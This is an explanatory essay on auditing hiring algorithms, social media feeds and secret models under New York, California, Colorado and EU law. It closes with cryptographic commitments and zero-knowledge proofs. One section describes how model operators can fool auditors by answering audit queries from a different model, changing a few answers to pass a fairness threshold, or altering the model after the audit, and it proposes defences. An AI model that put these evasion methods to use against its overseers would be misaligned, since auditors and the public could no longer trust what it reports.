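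Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' true selection rates and *p̄* is their average. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the gap. *n* is about 356 for rates of 40% and 30%, and about 1,470 for rates of 40% and 35%. Few employers have that many applicants from every ethnic group, and the city leaves the auditor to judge whether the data are sufficient.

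An auditor with too little data may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, or use "test data", for which the city has set no requirements. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, which employers and vendors had published in 44 reports. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors produced candidates' scores with a random number generator, and such scores can't show how the tool treats real people. Where auditors combined records, readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

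Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the city does not let auditors infer it. The auditor leaves these people out of the ratios and reports how many there were. Some people were left out in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how the ratios would change if all of them belonged to one group. Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 100 people of unknown sex, all of whom were women. If the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 120 of 500 women, or 24%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it selected them all, the rate would be 44% and the ratio would rise to 1.1.

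In the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check this way fell below 0.8. That case is unlikely, since the missing people will rarely all come from one group. When the researchers assumed the missing people were divided among the groups in the same way as everyone else, the share of ratios below 0.8 was 28%.

Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a critique from the auditing firm Holistic AI, argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men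 to get an interview. A better audit would use the employer's actual cut-off.

### What students found when they looked for the audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Using these searches and a later survey of the employers, the researchers confirmed 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it represents shops and restaurants poorly.

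The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Each employer decides whether its own use is covered, and outsiders cannot see how much weight a manager gave a score. They therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law or exempt from it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. The law gives applicants no similar way to opt out.

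Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a larger discrimination suit. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may be why only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8.

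The later, larger collection looks worse, with 53% of its audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because a single audit can report dozens of ratios, many for small groups, so one low figure may be chance. Of the individual breakdowns by sex, race or the two combined that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8, and none of these were by sex alone.

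The audit reports were mostly tables with minimal explanation, and the researchers judged that none would help someone decide whether to apply. Candidates may ask to be assessed another way, but the employer must agree only where another law requires it, as one may for a person with a disability. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this when it describes candidates as having a right to "opt out".

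### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department waits for complaints before it investigates, and tells people to make them through the city's 311 telephone line. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

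The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The city agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and demonstrations of the tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out bias audits and may gain from stricter enforcement, the city refused to study why it receives so few complaints, set up a process to look for unreported violations, or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

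That answer is weak, because a complaint system cannot produce such evidence when applicants do not know what to complain about. The department's guidance asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, which applicants cannot do if the employer never disclosed the tool.

### California's opt-out and its exceptions

California approached the problem through privacy law. In September 2025, the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) cleared the state's rules on automated decisions. The rules cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A business that already uses software for these decisions has until 1 January 2027 to comply.

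Business groups opposed the draft rules. CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, argued that the privacy agency was creating opt-out rights that the legislature had not enacted, and that any opt-out should apply only to decisions made without human involvement. The final rules moved partly towards this position. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that they cover technology used to "replace or substantially replace" human decisions, so software that only advises a manager is not covered.

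Where the rules apply, a business must generally let people opt out before it uses the software. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* adds that the business must explain how it would make the decision about someone who opted out. Without that explanation, people can hardly judge the alternative.

A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. According to the National Law Review, the reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision. An employer that expects few appeals will probably find this cheaper than running a second selection process for everyone who opts out. If 1,000 people apply and 100 opt out, staff must read 100 extra applications before the employer can draw up a shortlist, whereas with an appeals process they would read only 20 if 20 rejected applicants appealed.

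A separate exception covers hiring decisions, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. An employer need not offer applicants an opt-out if it uses the software only to assess whether a person can do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. California does not require the kind of independent bias audit that might show whether a tool meets that last condition, so applicants will have to take the employer's word or go to the regulator.

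### Why Colorado repealed its first law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used these systems would also have had to run a risk-management programme and carry out yearly impact assessments, which are written studies of the harm a system might do. Legislators delayed the law from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, before it took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which drops all of these duties.

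Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" even as he signed the first law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Industry critics said the rules were unworkable and would burden small companies most. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, also point to federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that singled out the Colorado law and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

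In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the federal government moved to join the case, its first such move against a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered a request to suspend it. The judge's order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on that request. The lawsuit could therefore delay the new law too, and Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that xAI had signalled it would make a new request.

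The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires less of companies before a decision and gives people more specific rights afterwards. An employer must announce that it uses the software and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the software's part in the decision. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, look at the original evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output and not simply defer to it. These requirements demand far more than the 15 minutes that Germany's parliament budgeted for a challenge to a credit score.

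But the employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In an example from the draft regulations, an employer's software selects 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If the other 77 all asked for a review and each took half an hour, staff would spend 38.5 hours, about a working week, on one vacancy. An employer might well call that unreasonable. The explanation can also arrive a month after the decision. By then somebody else may have the job, so a review could show that the software was wrong without helping the person it rejected.

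The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* are stricter about explanations. An employer would have to give the main reasons for a rejection, disclose any score it used, and name the sources of the data. A company that cannot explain how its software affected the decision would be in breach. Employers could still withhold trade secrets if they told the applicant they were doing so. The attorney general took comments on the draft until at least 26 October (Davis Polk, 2026) and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

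Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, if it can be corrected. Employers must keep records for three years, including the software version they used where relevant. These records give investigators an audit trail, but the law doesn't require anyone to conduct an audit.

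### The same software under each law

| | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2023 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Software covered | Decides alone, outweighs every other factor or overrules people | Replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Has more than a trivial influence on the outcome |
| Independent bias audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Opt-out in advance | Only if another law requires an alternative | Yes, unless the employer offers a human appeal or meets the hiring exception | None |
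| Human review afterwards | None | If the employer offers it in place of the opt-out | Where commercially reasonable |

Which software a law covers matters as much as the rights it grants. Suppose an employer gives a software score and an interviewer's score equal weight. In New York the employer needs no audit, because the software does not outweigh the interviewer's score. In California the opt-out probably does not apply, because a person still plays a real part in the decision. Colorado's law covers the software, and the draft regulations use almost exactly this case as an example of what an employer must explain. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado's law is broader than California's in this respect, though much narrower than the act it replaced.

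### What federal agencies had to offer

The federal government made a similar change to the rules for its own agencies in March 2024, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10 on AI that affects people's rights, including software for screening applicants for federal jobs. Agencies had to give people a convenient way to opt out in favour of a human, where practicable. This requirement did not apply to systems used solely to detect fraud or investigate crime.

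The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with another, M-25-21, which has no general opt-out. Agencies that use "high-impact" AI must give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. As in Colorado, people can have a decision reviewed afterward but have no right to refuse the software beforehand. Neither memorandum applied to private employers.

### Is a human decision any better?

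The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no good general case for such a right. Huq considers several grounds for it, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and the wish for individual treatment. Human decision-makers often fall short on all of these, because they make mistakes, rely on stereotypes and cannot always explain their own reasoning. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. The law would then require better software, rather than offering people a way to avoid it as it does now.

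Some evidence supports Huq. Amsterdam found that its welfare caseworkers were biased too, though against different groups than its software was. Wright and colleagues point out that no law requires employers to publish the bias of their human recruiters. An applicant in New York who refuses the software therefore moves from a process with a published impact ratio, however flawed, to one without. An employer could calculate the same ratio for its recruiters' decisions, and a law that offers a human alternative could reasonably require it.

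But Huq's alternative depends on audits that work, and New York's do not yet show whether a tool picks people who can do the job. The required ratios only compare groups with each other, so a tool that selected candidates at random would tend to do very well. Until the law also requires tests of accuracy, applicants cannot know whether the decision they are refusing is a good one.

A human alternative also makes it less likely that every employer will reject the same good candidate, a benefit that comparisons of average accuracy leave out. Suppose ten employers each have a recruiter who wrongly rejects 30% of good candidates, and the recruiters' mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. Now suppose all ten buy software that wrongly rejects only 20% but makes the same mistake about the same person every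 time. One good candidate in five is then rejected by all ten employers. This example exaggerates the difference, because real recruiters share some prejudices and real employers adjust their software. Still, applying elsewhere is a much less effective form of exit when every employer uses the same tool.

### When opting out becomes a bad sign

A right to refuse can also hurt the people who use it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, half of them strong candidates and half weak, and everyone knows the software is fairly good at telling them apart. Weak candidates have more reason to avoid it. If 100 of them opt out along with 25 strong ones, the groups look like this:

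| | Strong | Weak | Share who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opted out | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| Stayed | 475 | 400 | 54% |

An employer that knows these figures will be suspicious of anyone who opts out. Strong candidates who opted out for privacy or principle then do better to accept the software. If 15 of the 25 accept it, only 10 of the remaining 110, or 9%, are strong, and the employer has more reason to be suspicious. Economists call this process unravelling. By the end, everyone still has the right to refuse, but only people with nothing to lose use it. Credit scoring has a similar effect when people who avoid borrowing lose points for their short records.

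The outcome depends on who opts out and why. Suppose 60 of the strong candidates know the software would judge them on false information, such as another person's criminal record or an employment gap that never happened. If they opt out along with the first 25 strong candidates, 85 of the 185 people who opt out are strong, or 46%, compared with 51% of those who stay. Refusal is then a very weak sign of a poor candidate, and an employer that ignored everyone who refused would lose many good candidates.

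People with wrong data are also the strongest counterexample to Huq's argument. A system that is right about 95% of applicants may be certain to get these ones wrong, and they often know it. But a human reviewer helps only by looking beyond the false record, because a recruiter who reads the same file will probably reach the same result. Colorado combines a right to correct data with a reviewer who examines the original evidence. That suits these applicants better than an opt-out alone would, provided they learn of the error while the job is still open.

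Employers can prevent much of the unravelling by not telling the person who makes the decision which candidates asked for human assessment. They could also send a random sample of all applications to human assessors, so that being in that group reveals little about a candidate. Colorado's draft regulations forbid retaliation against people who use their rights, and California's rules require employers to tell people that they have similar protection. Such bans are hard to enforce against a recruiter who marks a candidate down for opting out but doesn't say so. An auditor could look for this by comparing the selection rates of similar candidates who did and did not opt out, but only if the employer recorded who opted out.

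## Social media feeds under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest social media platforms to undergo an independent audit every year and to let users turn off the personal ranking of their feeds. American hiring laws mostly offer applicants only one of these safeguards, either an audit or a way to refuse the software. Researchers have also run experiments on what happens to people who turn off personal ranking.

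In a ranked feed, software called a recommender system chooses which posts a person sees and in what order. It typically uses the person's past behaviour to predict which posts they will click on, comment on or keep watching. A chronological feed puts the newest posts first.

### What the largest platforms must do

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month, as the legal scholar Steve Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Commission decides which services qualify and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Its list includes Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok. In August 2026, the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine.

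Articles 34 and 35 require these companies to assess their services every year for "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or users' mental health, and to reduce those risks. Article 37 requires the yearly audit, which the company pays for. The auditor's conclusion on each duty can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If a conclusion is anything other than "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the company must publish a reply that justifies any refusal to make them.

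Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. This version need not be chronological, so a video platform could show everyone in a country the same popular clips.

Article 40 lets researchers study what is publicly visible on a platform, and researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data for a specific project. The platform may object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. The platform chooses and pays its auditor, but not these researchers.

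### Two audits of X

X, formerly Twitter, chose FTI Consulting for its first audit. According to X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), a team of ten, including a machine learning specialist, worked from March to August 2024. FTI declared that its fee did not depend on the result and that nobody on the team had done any work for X in the previous year. FTI aimed for a "reasonable level of assurance", which it defined as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee".

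The auditors tested some of X's claims. X said its form for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but they found that it worked worldwide. They also found that X seemed to apply its content rules differently to accounts with many followers or "verified" status. They could not get enough evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and fairly.

FTI's harshest conclusions about X concerned its risk assessment, as John Albert describes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). FTI found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X claimed to have assessed the data risks separately but never produced the document. It also counted its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people only as a safeguard. FTI expected X to consider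 whether leaving the posts up might also create risks.

X refused to follow the recommendations on risk, arguing that the Commission was investigating the same duties and might disagree with FTI. It hired the accounting firm BDO for the next audit.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives an overall opinion of "negative" because BDO left ten duties untested. Otherwise, the opinion would have been "positive with comments". The Commission was investigating X over those ten duties, and BDO said it could not design proper tests without seeing the Commission's evidence. One of the ten was the duty to handle reports of illegal content promptly and fairly. FTI's earlier audit had lacked evidence on that duty, so neither audit established whether X complied with it.

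The untested duties also included those on deceptive design, the public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data. BDO's report came out in late November 2025, and on 5 December the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches in those three areas.

### Have accounting firms turned the audits into paperwork?

Before the first audit reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned that large accounting firms would take over the work and reduce it to a routine. The EU's audit rules let a firm that already audits a company's finances audit its platform duties too, and such a firm might hesitate to upset a valuable client. The platform also drafts the benchmarks for its own audit. If the auditor thinks a benchmark should be better, the rules point towards a "positive with comments" opinion rather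 than a "negative" one. This goes further than the ritual auditing that Power described, since the platform both sets the benchmarks and pays the auditor. Auditors of AI developers can face the same conflict of interest when the developer pays them.

The first part of the prediction came true immediately, when three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert found that auditors examining the risk duties mostly checked whether procedures and documents existed. The law requires platforms to carry out a new risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this assessment, but did not say whether any past launch had needed one.

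The firms' industry group also advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress therefore received no opinion on their risk duties. The firms have reason to be cautious, since a conclusion that the Commission later contradicted could expose them to legal claims. But the practice leaves platforms without an audit opinion on the duties where regulators already suspect a problem.

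The overall results appear to count against the warning. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, 19 of the 21 platforms whose reports had appeared by early December 2025 received a negative overall opinion.

However, a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. KPMG (2026), which audits some of the platforms, found that only 6% of individual conclusions were negative in the second round, down from 11% in the first. If a platform had 60 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, its chance of avoiding one would be only about 2% (0.94 to the power of 60). Nearly all platforms could therefore fail even if auditors were lenient. BDO's report also shows that a "negative" conclusion can mean that a duty was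 not tested.

The audit firms have still given paying clients negative opinions on some matters. According to KPMG, content moderation drew the most negative opinions in the second round, and many platforms had trouble with their transparency reports, for which the law lists the required contents. On the open-ended risk duties, only FTI gave a negative conclusion in the first round. This supports a narrower version of the warning by Terzis and colleagues, that auditors will enforce a checklist but avoid judgements a client could dispute.

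The drop from 11% to 6% may mean that platforms improved, or that they and their auditors learned what would pass. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, produced with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared the platforms' first two sets of risk reports and found no meaningful progress in how they dealt with threats to elections and civic debate. This makes improvement a less likely explanation for the drop where the risk duties are concerned, but it provides little evidence about the other duties.

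X was able to change its auditor. If the Commission appointed the auditors and paid them from a fee like the yearly supervisory fee that large platforms already pay it, a platform could not replace an auditor whose conclusions it disliked.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The fine on X, which President Trump called censorship, was the first under the Digital Services Act. X appealed in February 2026, and the appeal continues. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to improve researchers' access to data, including advertising data, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, and an independent auditor must check the result.

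The next fines went to shopping sites. By June 2026, the Commission had fined two companies, the second of which was Temu (Loyens & Loeff, *The Commission takes the lead*). In July, it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to control sales of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*).

In July 2026 the Commission also objected to features of Facebook and Instagram that it considers addictive, including endless scrolling and personalised recommendations (MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026)). The same month it issued preliminary findings that TikTok accounts for minors were not safe enough (EUbusiness' *EU charges TikTok with breaching online safety rules for children* (2026)).

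On 6 November the Commission turned to TikTok's main "For You" feed. The more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, which the Commission says can harm vulnerable adults and minors. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based feed (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments.

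The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a similar pattern. It reports that users of Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, had seen scam advertisements billions of times in the EU, and that the risk had remained largely unchanged through four of Meta's yearly assessments. Facebook and Instagram are also among the services whose first auditors gave no opinion on the risk duties. Both companies can still contest the findings. Separately, Meta has made binding commitments to simplify its tools for reporting content and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

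### Leaving the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram

The largest test of leaving a ranked feed took place in the United States, before the EU's rules existed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, about half of each group, chosen at random, had a chronological feed, while the others kept the ranked one.

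People with chronological feeds used the platforms much less. On Facebook, participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those who switched to a chronological feed spent 37% more. Switching cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). This drop gives a company that sells ads a strong reason not to promote its chronological feed.

The content also changed, in some ways for the worse. On Facebook, people saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from politically moderate friends. They also saw more political content, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, apparently because ranking had kept some of that material out of view.

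Switching away from ranked feeds had no detectable effect on political polarisation, knowledge of politics or the other main attitudes the researchers measured. But three months may be too short to change views people have held for years. Only the participants switched, so their friends, news outlets and politicians were still writing posts for an audience with ranked feeds. Abolishing ranking for everyone could therefore have quite a different effect.

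### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Meta had changed its ranked feed during the experiment. Around the election it introduced dozens of emergency measures, some of which reduced the spread of misleading news. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) found that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about a quarter during this period and later rose again.

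The study thus compared participants who had chronological feeds with people whose ranked feeds showed less content from untrustworthy sources than usual. In an ordinary month, the ranked feed might not have had such an advantage over the chronological one. The emergency measures could also have hidden an effect on attitudes by making the two groups' experiences more alike. Guess and colleagues replied that their paper had acknowledged that a different algorithm might give different results.

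The election cannot be rerun to settle the dispute, but a dated record of every ranking change would show which versions of the feed people had used. Academics controlled the original study's analysis, while Meta ran the systems and supplied the data. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, called this arrangement "independence by permission". Article 40 should let vetted researchers request records of ranking changes without depending on a company's goodwill. They would still need to know that the platform was showing test accounts the same feed as ordinary users.

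### What switching off did not undo on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some participants had to change feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching ranking on separately from the effect of switching it off.

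Switching on the algorithmic feed increased people's activity and moved some of their opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, such as immigration and crime, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party allegiance and hostility towards the other side did not measurably change.

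Switching ranking off did not produce comparable shifts in the opposite direction, probably because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so it preserved part of the ranked feed's influence.

Switching to a chronological feed may even amplify the ranked feed's influence, because a chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most. For example, a user might follow 90 accounts that each post once a day, and the ranked feed might lead them to follow ten activists who each post nine times a day. After the switch, the activists would supply 90 of the 180 daily posts, or half the feed, although they are only a tenth of the accounts.

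Comparing the two effects is complicated because they were measured in different groups of people. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, and may have reacted to ranking more strongly than others would. A small sample is unlikely to explain why switching ranking off had no effect, since about three-quarters of the participants began on the ranked feed. The results also describe one platform's algorithm in 2023, and X has changed it since.

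On this evidence, the alternative feed protects people best if they choose it early. Someone who switches to it after years of recommendations would also need a way to find and unfollow the accounts that the ranking led them to follow, but Article 38 does not require platforms to offer one.

### A choice that did not last

Platforms do not routinely publish how many Europeans use their alternative feeds. About a quarter of participants in the X experiment were using the chronological feed before it began, but this is only a rough guide because they were active American users who had agreed to join a study. X also displays the two feeds side by side, so the share is probably lower on platforms where the alternative is harder to find.

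Meta's Facebook and Instagram apps made users look for the feed without profiling, and switched back to the ranked feed whenever users closed and reopened them. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to remember the user's choice and make the option easier to reach. The court treated the automatic switch as a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from what they want. Meta said it would appeal.

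Each switch took only a few taps, but someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to make the same choice 3,650 times a year. Instagram would have passed an audit that checked only whether the option existed, but an auditor who chose the option, closed the app and opened it again would have seen in under a minute that the choice had not been saved.

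## Proving how a secret model was used without revealing it

An auditor could have caught Instagram's disappearing setting with an ordinary phone, because the app treated everyone alike. Someone auditing a secret scoring or ranking model often can't assume this. The operator may recognise the auditor's queries, answer them with an acceptable model and use a different one on the public. With cryptography, the operator can publish a sealed fingerprint of its model and then prove that particular outputs came from that model without revealing it. In November 2026 researchers reported such proofs for some very large language models, though each proof still takes dozens of times as long as the computation it checks.

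### Answering the auditor from a different model

Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, which regulators search for scams. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were using, repeatedly run the same searches, and deleted the advertisements that came up. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite the case as an example of an operator cleaning up only what the regulator will see.

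In an audit for bias, an operator may need to change very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends a lender's model applications from 200 men and 200 women. The lender fails if the acceptance rates differ by more than 5 percentage points, and the true gap is 6 points in favour of men. Accepting one more woman raises the women's rate by half a point, so the lender can pass by changing two of the 400 answers. In general, the lender must change at least this many:

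(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

The auditor can check for changed answers by including cases whose real answers it already knows, perhaps from an ordinary customer account. But with five such cases, the chance that either of the lender's two changes affects one of them is only about 2.5%.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who has no outside knowledge and can query only a single audit interface cannot detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The lender knows the questions and the fairness measure, so it can prepare answers that look exactly like a fair model's. Passing the audit then shows that the interface complies, but may not show whether the service does.

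An operator can also answer honestly during the audit and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that must keep the answers it gave the auditor but may change all the others. If the platform's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling. After an audit covering a tenth of all possible applicants, such a platform could still change its answers about the rest.

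Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's questions from the operator. The operator first records its answers to a large set of cases. The auditor then looks up some of them by private information retrieval, which fetches entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. To be fairly sure of passing, the operator must make the whole set look fair. In tests on credit, reoffending and hate-speech data, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching manipulation, but the chance stayed very small when one group made up only 8% of the cases. The operator could still answer the entire set with a model that the public never encounters.

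### Fixing the model without showing it

In *Accountable algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues describe a cryptographic approach to secret decision rules. They aimed for procedural regularity, which *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), an earlier summary of the work, defines as applying a previously announced rule consistently in every case. The rule can stay secret if the operator commits to it beforehand.

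Before the audit, the operator publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. To make it, the operator runs the weights file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

A hash alone would not hide a simple model. The invented credit-score formula had only three weights. A rival who guessed that each was a whole number between −200 and 200 would have about 64 million combinations to try, and a laptop could hash them all and find the match within minutes. The operator therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keeps that number secret.

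An operator could later open the envelope for a judge, but the judge would then see the model. A zero-knowledge proof makes it possible to check an output without opening the envelope.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose the credit agency wants to prove that it knows weights which match its published commitment and which give a certain applicant 390 points. In simplified form, it proceeds like this:

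1. The agency writes every step of the calculation in a table, such as 15 points × 10 years = 150, along with the steps that hash the weights. Each row must obey a fixed equation.
2. It encodes the table as a polynomial and commits to that as well.
3. A checker picks a random point. The agency reveals the polynomial's value there, with evidence that the value fits the commitment.
4. The checker tests whether the value satisfies the equations.

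The method works because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and the checker chooses from 2⁶⁴ numbers, a false table will pass about once in 18 trillion attempts. In practice, the agency derives the "random" point by hashing its own commitment, so it cannot pick a convenient one and the checker need not be online. It also mixes random numbers into the table so that the values it discloses reveal nothing about the weights.

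Some blockchains use such proofs to confirm batches of transactions. In a dispute over a credit score, the agency could use one to prove that its arithmetic was correct without giving its formula to an authority.

An operator can prove its answers to an auditor while using a different model for everyone else. Proofs prevent this only if the public can also demand them and check them against the same commitment as the auditor.

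### Twitter's ranking and ZKAudit

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) published the code for its recommendation algorithm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that the release left out the trained models, which determine how posts rank, and the data behind them. Outsiders could read the code but not check that it had produced any particular feed.

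The following month the computer scientist Daniel Kang proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to verify the ranking without revealing the weights, as Fortune (2023) reported. In September 2023 Kang wrote that a proof for Twitter's model took six hours with the first methods, and announced a faster system. The published code also went out of date. According to Slashdot's *X's New Algorithm Will Be Made Open Source in Seven Days*, Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to release the current code and do so again every four weeks. X would have to publish a new cryptographic commitment to the model whenever it changed, and the dates of these commitments would show outsiders when the changes happened.

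*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, which Kang also helped to design and which extends proofs to training. The operator commits to its training data and to the finished weights, and proves that training on the data produced those weights. An outsider can then propose a test. If the operator agrees, it runs the test on the committed data and model and publishes the result with a proof.

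One of these tests is for detecting hidden censorship. If a user suspects that a platform has buried a post, the operator can compare the post's score with those of a random sample of others and prove what share of them it outscores. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on a small film recommender. With 600 samples, they could estimate a film's percentile rank to within 5 percentage points, at a cost of $0.42. Estimating it to within one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59, because five times the precision requires about 25 times as many samples.

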